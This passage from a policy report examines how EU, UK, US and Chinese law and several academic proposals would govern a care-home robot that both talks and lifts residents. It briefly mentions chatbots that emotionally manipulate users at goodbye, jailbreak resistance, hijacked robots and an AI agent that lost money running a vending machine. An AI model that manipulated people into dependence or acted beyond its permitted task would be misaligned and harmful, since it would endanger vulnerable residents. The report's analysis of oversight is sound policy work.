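
Combining conversation and physical care could also lead a resident to trust the robot so much that she refuses to let anyone else wash her or help her out of bed. Hiring more carers would then cover the robot's hours, but she would still go without some of the care it gave her. She would be less likely to refuse if the robot had only lifted her in silence or only talked with her from a tablet. This is plausible, but the experiments with Nao and the analyses of GPT-4o can't confirm it.

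Researchers could begin with an inexpensive experiment to test whether a robot's presence in the room makes people stay longer after they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then rated its reply to their goodbye. The new experiment could have a robot give the same replies.

Researchers would need to follow people for months to learn about dependence. Some care homes could use a robot that both talks and lifts, while others use a silent lifting robot and the same conversational model on a tablet. After six months, the researchers would remove the machines for two weeks, with enough trained carers already on duty to do all the physical work, and count how many residents refused help from a person. If 30% refused after losing the combined robot and 10% after losing the separate machines, combining speech and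 physical care in one machine would have made residents more dependent. If the shares were about the same, combining them would not have added to residents' dependence.

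## Whether existing law leaves gaps when one machine falls under several regimes

A care home in the European Union that used the imagined robot would come under at least five EU laws, covering moving machinery, AI, personal data, hacking and compensation for injuries. Because each law deals with one aspect of the robot, the robot could still do harm that none of them prevents.

### Five laws for one robot

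| Law | Who owes the main duties | Check before sale or use | What continues afterwards | Who can order the robot out of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer | Risk assessment, sometimes with an outside examiner | Correcting or recalling unsafe machines | National market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, in stages up to 2 August 2028 | Providers of models and systems, and some deployers | An assessment of each high-risk system | Monitoring and incident reports | National authorities for systems, the European Commission for general-purpose models |
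| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since May 2018 | Usually the care home | The home's own impact assessment | Security, limits on storage, answering residents' requests | Data protection authorities, by banning the use of the data |
| Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from 11 December 2027 | The manufacturer | A security assessment, usually the manufacturer's own | Security updates and reports of attacks | National market surveillance authorities |
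| Product Liability Directive, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer and the makers of faulty components | None | Liability, including for updates | Nobody; courts award compensation |

The Machinery Regulation, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. The manufacturer must work out how people might use and misuse the robot, remove hazards where it can and reduce the rest. The robot then needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Most manufacturers do this themselves. An independent examiner, called a notified body, must take part if a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a hand is in the way. The notified body examines only that system.

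Nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers even a model frozen before sale, which does not evolve in the ordinary sense, because the model evolved during training and the results appear in operation. Most machine-learning components would then qualify. Intertek would presumably gain business if regulators agreed, but its reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a frozen model can be just as hard to predict as one that is still learning.

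National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can order the manufacturer to correct a dangerous robot and can have the robot recalled if the manufacturer fails to act. They can also act against a robot that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous.

Updates fit this system less well. Under the Machinery Regulation, a business that makes a "substantial modification" takes on all the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. But a change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it calls for new guards, protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. An over-the-air update that led the robot to clear walking frames out of the corridor would probably not count.

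The GDPR mostly binds the care home, because the home decides why the robot records residents. The law applies as soon as a robot collects personal data through cameras, microphones or biometric sensors, as a Viennese lawyer explains in News.at's *Humanoide Roboter zwischen AI Act, DSGVO und Haftung* (2026). A data protection authority can't recall the robot, but it can forbid the home to process the images, and the robot can't work without them. A similar order from Italy's authority in 2023 led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

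Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must normally provide security updates for at least five years. A manufacturer that is closing down must warn the authorities and its customers beforehand. A rule like this would have given the families who owned a Moxie some notice, but it would not have kept the company's servers running.

In Europe, the Product Liability Directive settles one of Calo's doubts about American law by counting software, including AI, as a product. The firm that wrote a faulty update therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that it supplied only information. An injured resident can claim from the robot's manufacturer even if the fault lay in another firm's model, without proving that anyone was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume one. A claim that the home supervised the robot badly still depends on national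 law, because in 2025 the Commission dropped a proposal for common rules on such claims.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants or recognising emotions, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

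The Omnibus also made the Machinery Regulation the main law for machines that contain a high-risk AI system, and most of the AI Act no longer applies to them directly. Before the amendment, manufacturers would have had to satisfy both laws. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment. The legislators said they aimed to reorganise the duties without abolishing them.

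To replace the AI Act's rules, the Commission must add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament and the member states' governments have empowered it to make. These must cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, as well as monitoring and incident reports after sale, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will therefore sell robots under the new Machinery Regulation for just over 18 months before the extra AI rules have to apply. The regulation's own provisions on autonomous machines will be in force during that time. But nothing in the Omnibus's changes to the Machinery Regulation restores the AI Act's rules if the Commission is late.

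More important for the care home, the Commission's instructions omit Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's performance, and stop using it if it appears dangerous. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent, since it regulates the businesses that make and sell machines. Other EU rules protect employees who work with machinery, but those rules don't cover residents. National rules on care homes may well require competent supervision, and member states remain free to protect people during a machine's use. EU law will still require the robot to be supervisable, but neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation will require the home to supervise it.

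Under a literal reading of the amended Act, only a few of its articles now apply to a high-risk system in machinery, and these do not include the bans on manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. Those bans would matter especially for a care-home robot. A court might reject the literal reading, or might treat the robot's conversation as a separate AI system to which the bans still apply.

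Whether the new AI rules will cover the care-home robot depends on how engineers build it. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if safety law also requires an outside assessment of that product, and here that depends on the disputed term "self-evolving". A manufacturer might avoid the question by fitting a conventional laser scanner that stops the arm when someone comes near. The general model would still choose what the robot does, but it would not perform the safety function. On a plain reading, no notified body would have to examine the model, and the AI rules due in 2028 would not apply to it. The scanner would prevent many collisions, but the robot could still bring the wrong pills or drop a resident, and the manufacturer would assess those risks itself.

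The robot's advertised purpose matters too. Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. If a manufacturer sold the robot as an aid for disabled people, and medical-device law required an outside assessment, the care home would have the duties in Article 26. The care home might avoid those duties by buying an identical robot sold for general help around the building.

### Who knows what along the supply chain

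Two papers from 2026 examine how the AI Act divides responsibility for AI agents. Both are mainly about software, but the care-home robot has the same kind of supply chain. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act doesn't define an "agent". An agent built on another company's general-purpose model is legally both a model and a system. The model's provider and the system's provider have different duties, and the deployer may have a third set.

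| | What it knows | What it controls | Its main EU duties for the care-home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained and tested the model | The model and its updates | Documentation, if the model counts as general-purpose; liability for a faulty component |
| Robot manufacturer | The motors, sensors and safety systems | The machine, and which updates to install | Machinery safety, cybersecurity and product liability |
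| Care home | The residents, the staff and what they ask of the robot | Its instructions, rooms and accounts | Data protection |

In the earlier example, the robot starts moving walking frames after an overnight software update. The model provider may have tested the update on tidying tasks without thinking of people who need a frame to stand up. The manufacturer can confirm that the brakes and scanner still work. The home's staff find a resident on the floor and don't know that the software changed. Together, the three have enough information to prevent a second fall, but each has only part of it.

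Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents worsen such differences in knowledge. In their view, the AI Act tacitly assumes that regulators can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. They illustrate the problem with an AI agent that ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the offices of Anthropic, its developer, but that test had not shown how it would behave at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. They also doubt that requiring companies to disclose more to each other is enough when responsibility is so scattered.

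The Omnibus strengthens disclosure. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. A system's original provider may also have to disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. But these improvements are in Article 25 of the AI Act, which no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery and is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. A large robot manufacturer can negotiate for the same information in a contract, but a small one may have to accept whatever the model provider offers.

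Providers of general-purpose models still have to give documentation to companies that build on them, whatever the product. The language model that plans the robot's work and talks with residents would normally count as general-purpose. The vision-language-action model that moves its arms might not, because the Commission's guidelines describe general-purpose models as generating language, images or video. The manufacturer could therefore have a legal right to information about the language model but not about the model that controls how the robot lifts people.

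Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing the agent's external actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the care-home robot, bringing water would fall under the machinery rules, while messaging a daughter about her mother's dizziness would fall under the strict GDPR rules on health data. The inventory could also reveal that "fetch what a resident asks for" includes medicines. The manufacturer and the care home would need to share information to compile it, because only the home knows where it keeps medicines.

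### A defined task for a general model

The Machinery Regulation prohibits the control system of a self-evolving, autonomous machine from making it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) presents the regulation's treatment of autonomy and human-robot interaction as a necessary update for smart robots. The rule on task and movement space suits a mowing robot very well, because its task is to cut grass and its space is the lawn.

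A care-home robot's movement space is also fairly easy to define. The manufacturer can specify which rooms the robot may enter, how fast it may move and how far it may reach, and a simple separate controller can enforce those limits even when the model makes a mistake.

Defining the task is harder. "Carry meal trays from the kitchen to the dining room" is a clear limit but leaves most of the model's abilities unused, while "assist residents with daily living" would let the robot be useful but rules out almost nothing. The regulation doesn't state how specific a task has to be. Even with a moderately narrow task such as "bring residents small objects on request", the robot could bring a full bottle of pills to a resident who had just hinted at suicide without leaving its task or its movement space.

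The duty to assess risks discourages vague definitions of a machine's task. A manufacturer that lists 20 tasks in ten kinds of room has 200 combinations to consider, before accounting for differences between residents. If it defines the task as anything a resident might want, it has to defend a risk assessment that it could never finish. A market surveillance authority could reasonably reject that assessment, but none has had the chance because the rule doesn't apply until January 2027.

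The rule may also not apply to every robot. If a frozen model isn't self-evolving, the limit on tasks doesn't apply to a robot that uses one. The regulation also excludes household appliances covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. It is unclear whether a humanoid that cooks and cleans in a private house counts as a household appliance. If it does, a robot in a care home would come under stricter machinery rules than the same robot in the home of a frail person who lives alone.

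### Human review when the decision is a movement

The GDPR gives people some protection when a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually contest the result, explain their own view and ask for a human to review the decision.

Suppose two residents ring for help at two in the morning and the robot has to choose which room to visit. It goes to the wrong one, and the other resident tries to reach the toilet alone and falls. The choice clearly has a significant effect on her. A review the next morning can't undo the fall, and nobody could have reviewed the choice while she was waiting.

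The right may not apply here. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score on which a lender relies heavily. A choice between residents based on their health records looks reasonably similar. A swerve to avoid a trolley seems much less like a decision in this sense, even if it knocks someone over. No court appears to have ruled on where a robot's movements fall between the two.

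The right would probably be most useful for challenging the rule that determines a robot's movements. For example, a resident whom the robot always visits last could ask a person to examine how the robot sets priorities, and the home could change those priorities. Human control over a single movement has to come before the movement is complete, through limits on the robot or through someone who can stop it.

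The AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and the Commission must carry this requirement over to machinery. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach a poor fit for agents meant to work largely without people. The evidence on supervision supports their view, since a supervising nurse could not react fast enough to catch a falling cup of tea.

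The Machinery Regulation is stricter about remote supervision. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that shows a remote supervisor what the machine is doing and warns of danger. The machine must not operate when this function is off. The supervisor may use the function only to start or stop the machine or move it to safety, and only while they can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly.

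That makes sense on a building site, but in a bedroom it might require a camera feed of a resident undressing. The GDPR requires the home to collect no more personal data than it needs. The manufacturer could perhaps satisfy both laws by sending only outlines of people and furniture. Regulators would have to decide whether outlines give the supervisor the "complete and accurate view" that the regulation demands.

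### Records of the same accident

Several laws would require someone to keep records about the robot, for different lengths of time.

| Record | How long | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | At least 10 years after sale | Machinery Regulation |
| Versions of safety software, and interventions in the system | 5 years after the upload | Machinery Regulation |
| Decisions by software safety systems in self-evolving machines | 1 year after collection | Machinery Regulation |
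| Logs of high-risk AI systems | At least 6 months | AI Act; the rule for machinery awaits the Commission |
| Recordings of residents | No longer than necessary | GDPR |

A careful company can mostly comply with all of these retention periods, even though they look contradictory. It can delete video that it no longer needs and keep a log showing that the machine's arm stopped at 10:42. The GDPR also lets companies keep personal data that they need for legal claims.

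The time limits cause more trouble for the injured person. The Machinery Regulation requires a one-year record of the safety system's data, solely so that authorities can check conformity. If a resident falls on 1 March 2028, the manufacturer may delete that data after 1 March 2029. Under the Product Liability Directive, she has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of her injury, the defect and who was responsible. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, but only for evidence the manufacturer still has.

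The one-year record also omits much of what an investigator would want, because it covers only decisions by safety systems. If the robot brought a resident a full bottle of pills, the record might show a normal journey with no obstacles. The conversation that led to the journey could be in the model provider's logs or the care home's system, or it might not have been recorded at all. The Machinery Regulation does not require anyone to keep records of the conversation and the movement together, with matching times, so that an investigator can see how one led to the other. The Commission could add such a duty when it carries over the AI Act's rules on logs.

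### A named entity in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with divided responsibility through a company called the authorised self-driving entity. Before the government authorises a car, this company must show it has the money and competence for the role. The car must drive safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. If nobody on board is responsible for driving, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

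The company remains responsible after the sale. The authorities can fine it, and they can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it hides certain safety information. An injured person doesn't have to work out whether a sensor, a map or an update caused the crash, because under a 2018 law the car's insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of it yet.

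The Act applies only to road vehicles, and its approach would be harder to use in a care home. Parliament knew it was replacing the driver, whose duties are set out in centuries of traffic law and a driving test. The care-home robot takes over parts of several jobs, including those of a carer, a porter and a companion, and no single test covers all three. A named company could still be responsible for the whole robot, but someone would first have to decide what standard it must meet.

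### Divided regulators in the United States

American law divides robots mostly by where people use them and what the seller promises.

| Situation | Main authority | Whom or what it protects |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is a car | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for defects, states for permission to operate | Road users |
| A family buys the robot for its house | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Consumers |
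| The robot injures a nurse at work | Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or a state equivalent | Employees |
| The manufacturer sells it for lifting patients | Food and Drug Administration | Patients |
| The robot acts as a companion | States with laws on companion chatbots | People who talk with it |

The same model of robot can therefore come under different regulators without any change to its hardware. If it drops a nursing home resident and injures the nurse who tries to catch her, the workplace agency can investigate the nurse's injury but not what happened to the resident. State nursing home inspectors can examine whether the home kept the resident safe, but they can't recall the robot. The consumer agency can seek a recall if a robot bought by a care home counts as a consumer product, which may be open to dispute. That agency doesn't approve most products before sale.

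Existing law may also fail to protect the resident who asks the robot for the whole bottle of pills. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. A talking robot that builds a relationship with its user could well fall under this law, and its operator could comply by having the robot give the resident a helpline number. The law regulates what the robot tells her and doesn't require it to leave the pills in the cupboard. A product-safety engineer who tested how the robot carries bottles might also find nothing wrong.

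Injury lawsuits fill some of these gaps, since a jury could find that a robot is defective if it offers a helpline number and then delivers the pills. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and their results can vary from state to state. Europe divides oversight between authorities in a similar way, but its machinery law makes one manufacturer responsible for the physical safety of the whole robot before sale, wherever a business uses it.

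### Which gaps are real

Following one robot through all these laws shows the gaps more specifically than the separate ratings by Perlo and colleagues. A gap is real if the danger would remain even if every company obeyed the rules as written. A rule is merely untested if its words might cover the danger but no court or regulator has decided whether they do. In other cases, legislators have made the rule, but engineers or officials have yet to supply the details.

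| Problem | Status at the end of 2026 | Would it exist without both speech and movement? |
|---|---|---|
| No duty on the home, under EU machinery or AI law, to assign competent supervisors | Real at EU level; national care rules may fill it | Yes |
| No right for the manufacturer to the model provider's technical help | Real, unless a contract provides it | Yes |
| No outside check of a general model that performs no safety function | Probably real | Yes |
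| No linked record of a request and the movement that followed | Real for now | No |
| How narrow a "defined task" must be | Untested | Yes |
| Whether a movement can be a reviewable decision | Untested | Yes |
| Whether remote supervision can respect privacy in a bedroom | Untested | Yes |
| Safety standards for walking robots | Delayed | Yes |

Both the standards and the official guidance are substantially delayed. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a trade magazine's review of five international standards relevant to humanoid and legged robots, none of which was available at the time of the review. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that by November 2026 the Commission had issued provisional chapters of its guidance on cybersecurity, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet agreed on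 the chapter about AI safety functions, where a manufacturer would look for a definition of "self-evolving", and were still finishing the chapter on autonomous mobile machines.

The law applies even when standards are late, so manufacturers must still assess their robots' risks. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises them to use current technical standards and take account of the latest science. They may also rely on AI Act standards until there are equivalents for machinery. But a product that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without such a standard, two careful companies could reach different conclusions about how gently a robot must lower a resident, and an inspector would have no agreed figure to check them against.

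Most of the real gaps in existing law would affect a silent lifting robot as much as one that talks. They arise because responsibility for a machine is split between several companies and because the law regulates its sale more closely than its use. One gap is specific to robots that both talk and act, because the rules don't connect a request to the movement that follows. Europe's record-keeping rules may leave investigators unable to trace which request led to a movement, and California's rules may allow a robot to give a suicidal resident appropriate advice while handing them a bottle of something they could use to harm themselves.

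## Proposed ways to govern systems with broad reach

Requiring robots to record each request together with the movement that followed would close one of these gaps fairly easily. Most of the others are harder. Researchers, a robotics company and the Chinese government have proposed six approaches. The approaches differ on whether to regulate a robot's job, its abilities, the companies behind it, its place in people's lives, each permission to use it, or the whole machine.

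### Certifying a robot for a stated job

Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to test and certify embodied AI before the public can use it. The manufacturer would supply a "model card" describing how the robot's model was trained, how it performed in safety tests and where the robot is meant to operate. Evaluators would check, among other things, whether the robot stays within that domain, resists jailbreaking and behaves in a real building as it did in simulation. Legislators could make it illegal to use the robot outside that domain. The robot might also have to broadcast its identity and carry a "black box" that preserves its sensor data, and if possible its reasoning, from the minutes before an accident.

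The tests would depend on the risk, so a children's toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. A care-home robot might get a certificate for carrying meals and linen, and need a separate one for lifting people. This would make supervision easier, because a nurse who saw the robot holding a pill bottle would know it was acting outside its certificate without having to work out why it had the bottle.

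Perlo and colleagues leave open who would do the testing, but they think it unrealistic to expect it from the consumer-safety laboratories that now test materials and locks. A government could instead set up a national laboratory, perhaps inside an AI safety institute, or give the job to private firms. It is also unclear who would monitor the robots after they are sold.

Testing would be the main burden. Nobody can try every situation, so evaluators have to rely on statistics. If a robot completes *n* attempts without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, they need 30,000 attempts without a failure. Testing a robot to that standard in all 200 combinations of 20 tasks and ten kinds of room would take 6 million attempts. At one attempt a minute, 100 robots working continuously would need six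 weeks, and an over-the-air update might mean starting again. The same 100 robots could test one task in three kinds of room in 15 hours.

Certification therefore favours narrow robots, although people want general-purpose robots because they can do jobs that nobody listed. A maker could also word its application so broadly that the certificate ruled out almost nothing, as it could with the "defined task" in EU machinery law. Testing fetching and conversation separately could miss dangerous combinations of the two, though Perlo and colleagues call for tests that cover vision, language and action together.

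They acknowledge that black boxes would give hackers new data to steal. In a care home, that could include video of residents washing. They also raise the possibility of banning robots wherever a person could not step in. Read strictly, such a ban would stop a home from leaving a robot alone with a resident at night, when staff are scarcest.

Certification should be easier in places that engineers already understand. In June 2026 China's industry ministry asked for comments on planned standards for humanoid robots in electrical substations and appliance factories. *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026) reports that wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of a substation's inspection points, and that a lack of standards has held back the humanoids that could. A substation has fixed equipment and trained staff, so its standard is much easier to write than one for a care home.

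### Keeping robots specialised

Vermeer and colleagues begin with what an attacker could do with a hijacked robot. They borrow the principle of "least functionality" from cybersecurity, which in their proposal means that a machine should have only the features its job needs and that someone should have to justify each extra one. The principle applies to joints, sensors, strength and computing power. A robot that carries trays, for example, doesn't need fingers that can open a medicine bottle.

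They would ban armed general-purpose robots from all civilian use and mostly restrict other robots by place. A robot vacuum cleaner would be fine in most offices but not in the Oval Office. They also list possible rules, as examples for further study, and several would change the care-home robot:

- Limits on its grip and range of motion would help keep it from pinching people as it lifts them.
- It would receive software updates only by wire, while at rest at an authorised charging station.
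- It would accept wireless signals only from authorised people, who could steer it out of trouble much as air traffic controllers direct pilots.
- It would announce its location and status, and respond to transmitters that tell robots to keep away.
- Its control system could not contain AGI. A narrower model would run the robot, though an AGI might have helped to create that model.

Legislators would write the bans, and Vermeer and colleagues want a dedicated authority to oversee them. Their approach mainly addresses the problem that officials faced in RAND's crisis exercises, because limiting what each robot can do helps if nobody can stop thousands of them quickly.

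Specialisation would also make it easier to take a system out of service routinely. A care home with a tray carrier, a hoist and a chat assistant on a tablet can lose any one of them and keep the other two. But it has to buy and maintain three machines, and none of them can do the odd jobs that fall between their tasks. Vermeer and colleagues concede that almost all restrictions, if not all, would have a meaningful economic cost.

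The care-home robot would still carry things but could lose most of its conversation. A model that can talk about anything needs either a data centre or a powerful computer on board. Read strictly, the wireless rule would cut off the data centre, and least functionality is a reason not to install the powerful computer.

Enforcement may be the approach's greatest weakness. Vermeer and colleagues expect that some makers would follow the letter of a ban while defeating its purpose, that malicious ones would ignore it, and that inspectors might struggle to check so many machines. A ban also has to deal with combined systems that nobody sells as a product. A care home could buy a tray carrier and a chat assistant, both legal, and connect them with software so that the assistant directs the carrier, and neither manufacturer would have broken the rule.

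### Making responsibility follow control

Liu would start by making sure that governments know where the robots are and what they do. Reporting would cover the most affected sectors, where large deployers, platform companies and robot installers would regularly file reports in a standard form. Each report would list the model version, provider, site, tasks, robot operating hours and effects on staff.

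Every company in the supply chain would also have duties that match the decisions it controls, such as reporting incidents. Liu would have the companies keep records that connect a model version and an installer's settings to what happened on site, rather than make them all jointly liable. These records would be somewhat like the lists of components that software companies keep for their programs. When an update led the care-home robot to move walking frames, such records would at least have connected the resident's fall to the new version.

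Certain changes in the reports would automatically trigger a review. In Liu's warehouse example, a review starts if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while staff hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%, or if one platform controls more than half of the automated work in a region. The government might then require advance notice to workers, retraining partly paid for by the firm, or a faster competition review. A fund financed by employers or by a charge on deployment would support the people affected.

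Suppose that a care home's robots work 100 hours a week one year and 130 the next, while carers' hours on night rounds fall from 140 to 120. The 30% rise and 14% fall trigger a review. If carers' hours instead fell by 9% a year, there would be no review, even though they would be down 17% after two years. A percentage increase also can't be calculated for a home that had no robots the year before. Liu calls the thresholds illustrative and wants governments to revise them, so these faults are more in the example than in the idea.

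Labour ministries and competition authorities would presumably handle most of the oversight, because Liu wants to connect existing systems rather than replace them. The main burden is reporting, which could also expose trade secrets and information about employees. Liu would limit who can see the data and require less from small deployments, so a home that tried one robot would have less to report than a national chain. Companies might still manipulate the figures, for instance by renaming tasks, so Liu wants outside checks. Some model providers will be abroad, so the duties would apply mainly to selling or using robots in a given country.

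The proposal has a more basic safety limitation, because none of its triggers would stop a dangerous robot. Liu's warehouse would report safety incidents, but no threshold uses them. A government could add one, for example by suspending lifting if injuries per 10,000 operating hours doubled. Liu's reports would supply the operating hours, which are needed to tell whether injuries rose because the robots became more dangerous or because more robots were in use.

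### Grading duties by a machine's social role

Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, argue that the law has only two categories, things and persons, and that a companion robot fits neither. They would score each system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions (computing, physical action, social life and thinking) and classify it by its pattern of scores.

| Class | Examples | Main consequences |
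|---|---|---|
| Confined actor | Factory arm, recommendation algorithm | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
| Socially-aware interactor | Companion robot, AI tutor, elder-care assistant | Duties of care, openness about its limits, minimum continuity of service |
| Fully integrated agent | Possible future AGI | A limited legal personhood, similar to a company's |

The social score matters most, and it would depend on how people treat the machine as well as on what its maker intended. A robot bought for cleaning could move up a class if its owner came to rely on it for company. The manufacturer would assess the robot first, accredited auditors would check the result, and a public authority would keep the register and settle disputes. They would repeat the assessment after major updates, after a period such as 12 months, or when people reported that their relationship with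 the machine had changed.

The care-home robot would be a socially-aware interactor. Ning and Ding would give such robots some protection against "arbitrary deactivation", for the sake of the people who depend on them rather than the robots themselves. A rule like this might have spared some children the loss of their Moxie robots, if the company had been required to set money aside before it ran out.

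But the same protection could hinder an urgent withdrawal. The word "arbitrary" presumably allows safety orders, yet a maker or a family attached to the robot could dispute whether a particular order was justified. Officials would therefore need the power to stop the robot before hearing objections.

Classification would be expensive and uncertain. Ning and Ding admit that nobody has validated their combined scores, that attitudes to robots vary between cultures, and that makers might hide a robot's social functions to keep it in a lower class. Classifying a care home robot is also difficult because one resident may treat it as a friend while another treats it as a trolley.

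Legal personhood is the most controversial part. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use a machine's legal status to escape their own responsibility. Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. The care-home robot wouldn't qualify for personhood, so a government could adopt the duties of care without it.

### Permission for one robot, one task and one place

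In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026), who work with the robotics company Wybe Labs, propose grading permissions instead of machines. Their proposal has three layers. The developer tests the model's understanding of physical danger, an independent body tests the whole robot, and the site then grants one robot permission to do one class of task there. The robot's tests include recognising when not to act. For example, if a resident asks for her insulin, the robot should decline politely, call a nurse and record the exchange.

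To get even a provisional grant for the robot, the model would need to break fewer than 15% of its physical limits in testing. The leading models that Jindal and colleagues tested in 2025 broke more than 30%. In Eide and Holt's hypothetical example, a meal-delivery robot does well overall but scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750, so it may start work only under supervision.

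To earn more autonomy around residents, without touching them, the robot must meet four conditions:

- It works for at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site.
- People have to intervene no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours.
- It follows the required steps when something goes wrong, such as putting down what it holds and calling someone, at least 98% of the time.
- It has no unresolved injury or near miss.

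If the robot's record later worsens, its grant is suspended and it automatically loses a level of autonomy. The grant is revoked after any harm to a vulnerable person. Robots that physically help people always need live supervision, so the care-home robot could never lift a resident at night without a carer watching.

Eide and Holt call their thresholds informed but unproven proposals. The limit allows only one intervention in 400 hours. By a rough calculation that assumes interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them twice as often as the limit allows has a 41% chance of passing, while one exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of failing. A longer trial would more reliably separate robots that meet the limit from those that don't, but supervision is already the scheme's main cost. A robot with five such tasks would need 2,000 supervised hours, about a year's full-time work for one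 person.

ARC deals more directly with withdrawal than the other proposals. A home could suspend meal deliveries while letting the robot keep moving linen. But a grant covers one robot at one site, so revoking it would not by itself stop identical robots elsewhere. After a faulty update, someone would have to notice that grants were failing in many homes for the same reason.

Eide and Holt also leave open who would have the authority to issue, suspend and audit the credentials. Wybe Labs developed both the robot tests and the system of grants, and would presumably gain if governments adopted them. No regulator recognises either as a legal authorisation. The comment period for the grants ended on 30 November 2026.

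### China's proposed rules for the whole machine

China has proposed something closer to a single set of rules for a complete robot. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部) asked for comments on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. One covers ethics. According to Stan's *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (2026), the other eight cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine.

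None of these standards is in force. The ministry published its notice on 2 December 2026 and is taking comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to put the nine projects on the official drafting plan. If it does, drafters must still complete the standards and the authorities must adopt them before any manufacturer has to comply.

The planned ethics standard has drawn the most attention. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that it would require a humanoid to:

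- make clear that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on;
- limit "excessive" emotional companionship and never encourage emotional dependence;
- have a one-click switch that turns off its emotional mode;
- get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact;
- protect privacy automatically in private settings and delete stored data on time;
- carry a unique identity code that nobody can alter.

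The standard would also assign duties to everyone from developers to recyclers, who would have to destroy a scrapped robot's data permanently.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued separate ethical guidelines for robot research and development on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). They call for visible markers, ways for people to suspend or take over a robot, and precautions against over-reliance among children, older people and people with disabilities. The guidelines are for developers and are not a mandatory product standard.

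China's approach is attractive for the care-home robot because one ministry would consider the robot's motors, data and effect on residents together. A permanent identity code could help officials find every robot affected by a recall, if someone also tracks each robot's location and software. The data-recording standard would be a suitable place to require a joint record of requests and movements.

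Manufacturers would pay for testing and redesign. According to Stan, three of them, UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, are also helping to draft the ethics standard. These companies know what engineers can build, but they could also shape the requirements around their own products.

The ethical requirements would be hard to test. Inspectors can measure how hard a robot grips, but they have no comparable way to measure excessive companionship. A switch to turn off a language model's warmth may only instruct the model to be less friendly, because warmth is not a separate component. Asking for confirmation before intimate contact protects most people, but a resident with dementia may need washing and be unable to confirm.

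A more fundamental objection is that these rules depend on the robot's shape. An earlier draft from the same ministry, described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), defines humanoids partly by their human-like form. A care robot with wheels and one arm might not count, even if it ran the same model as a humanoid, fetched the same pills and inspired the same attachment in its users. Drafters could avoid this by basing the standards' scope on what a machine does.

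### One expert body or many regulators

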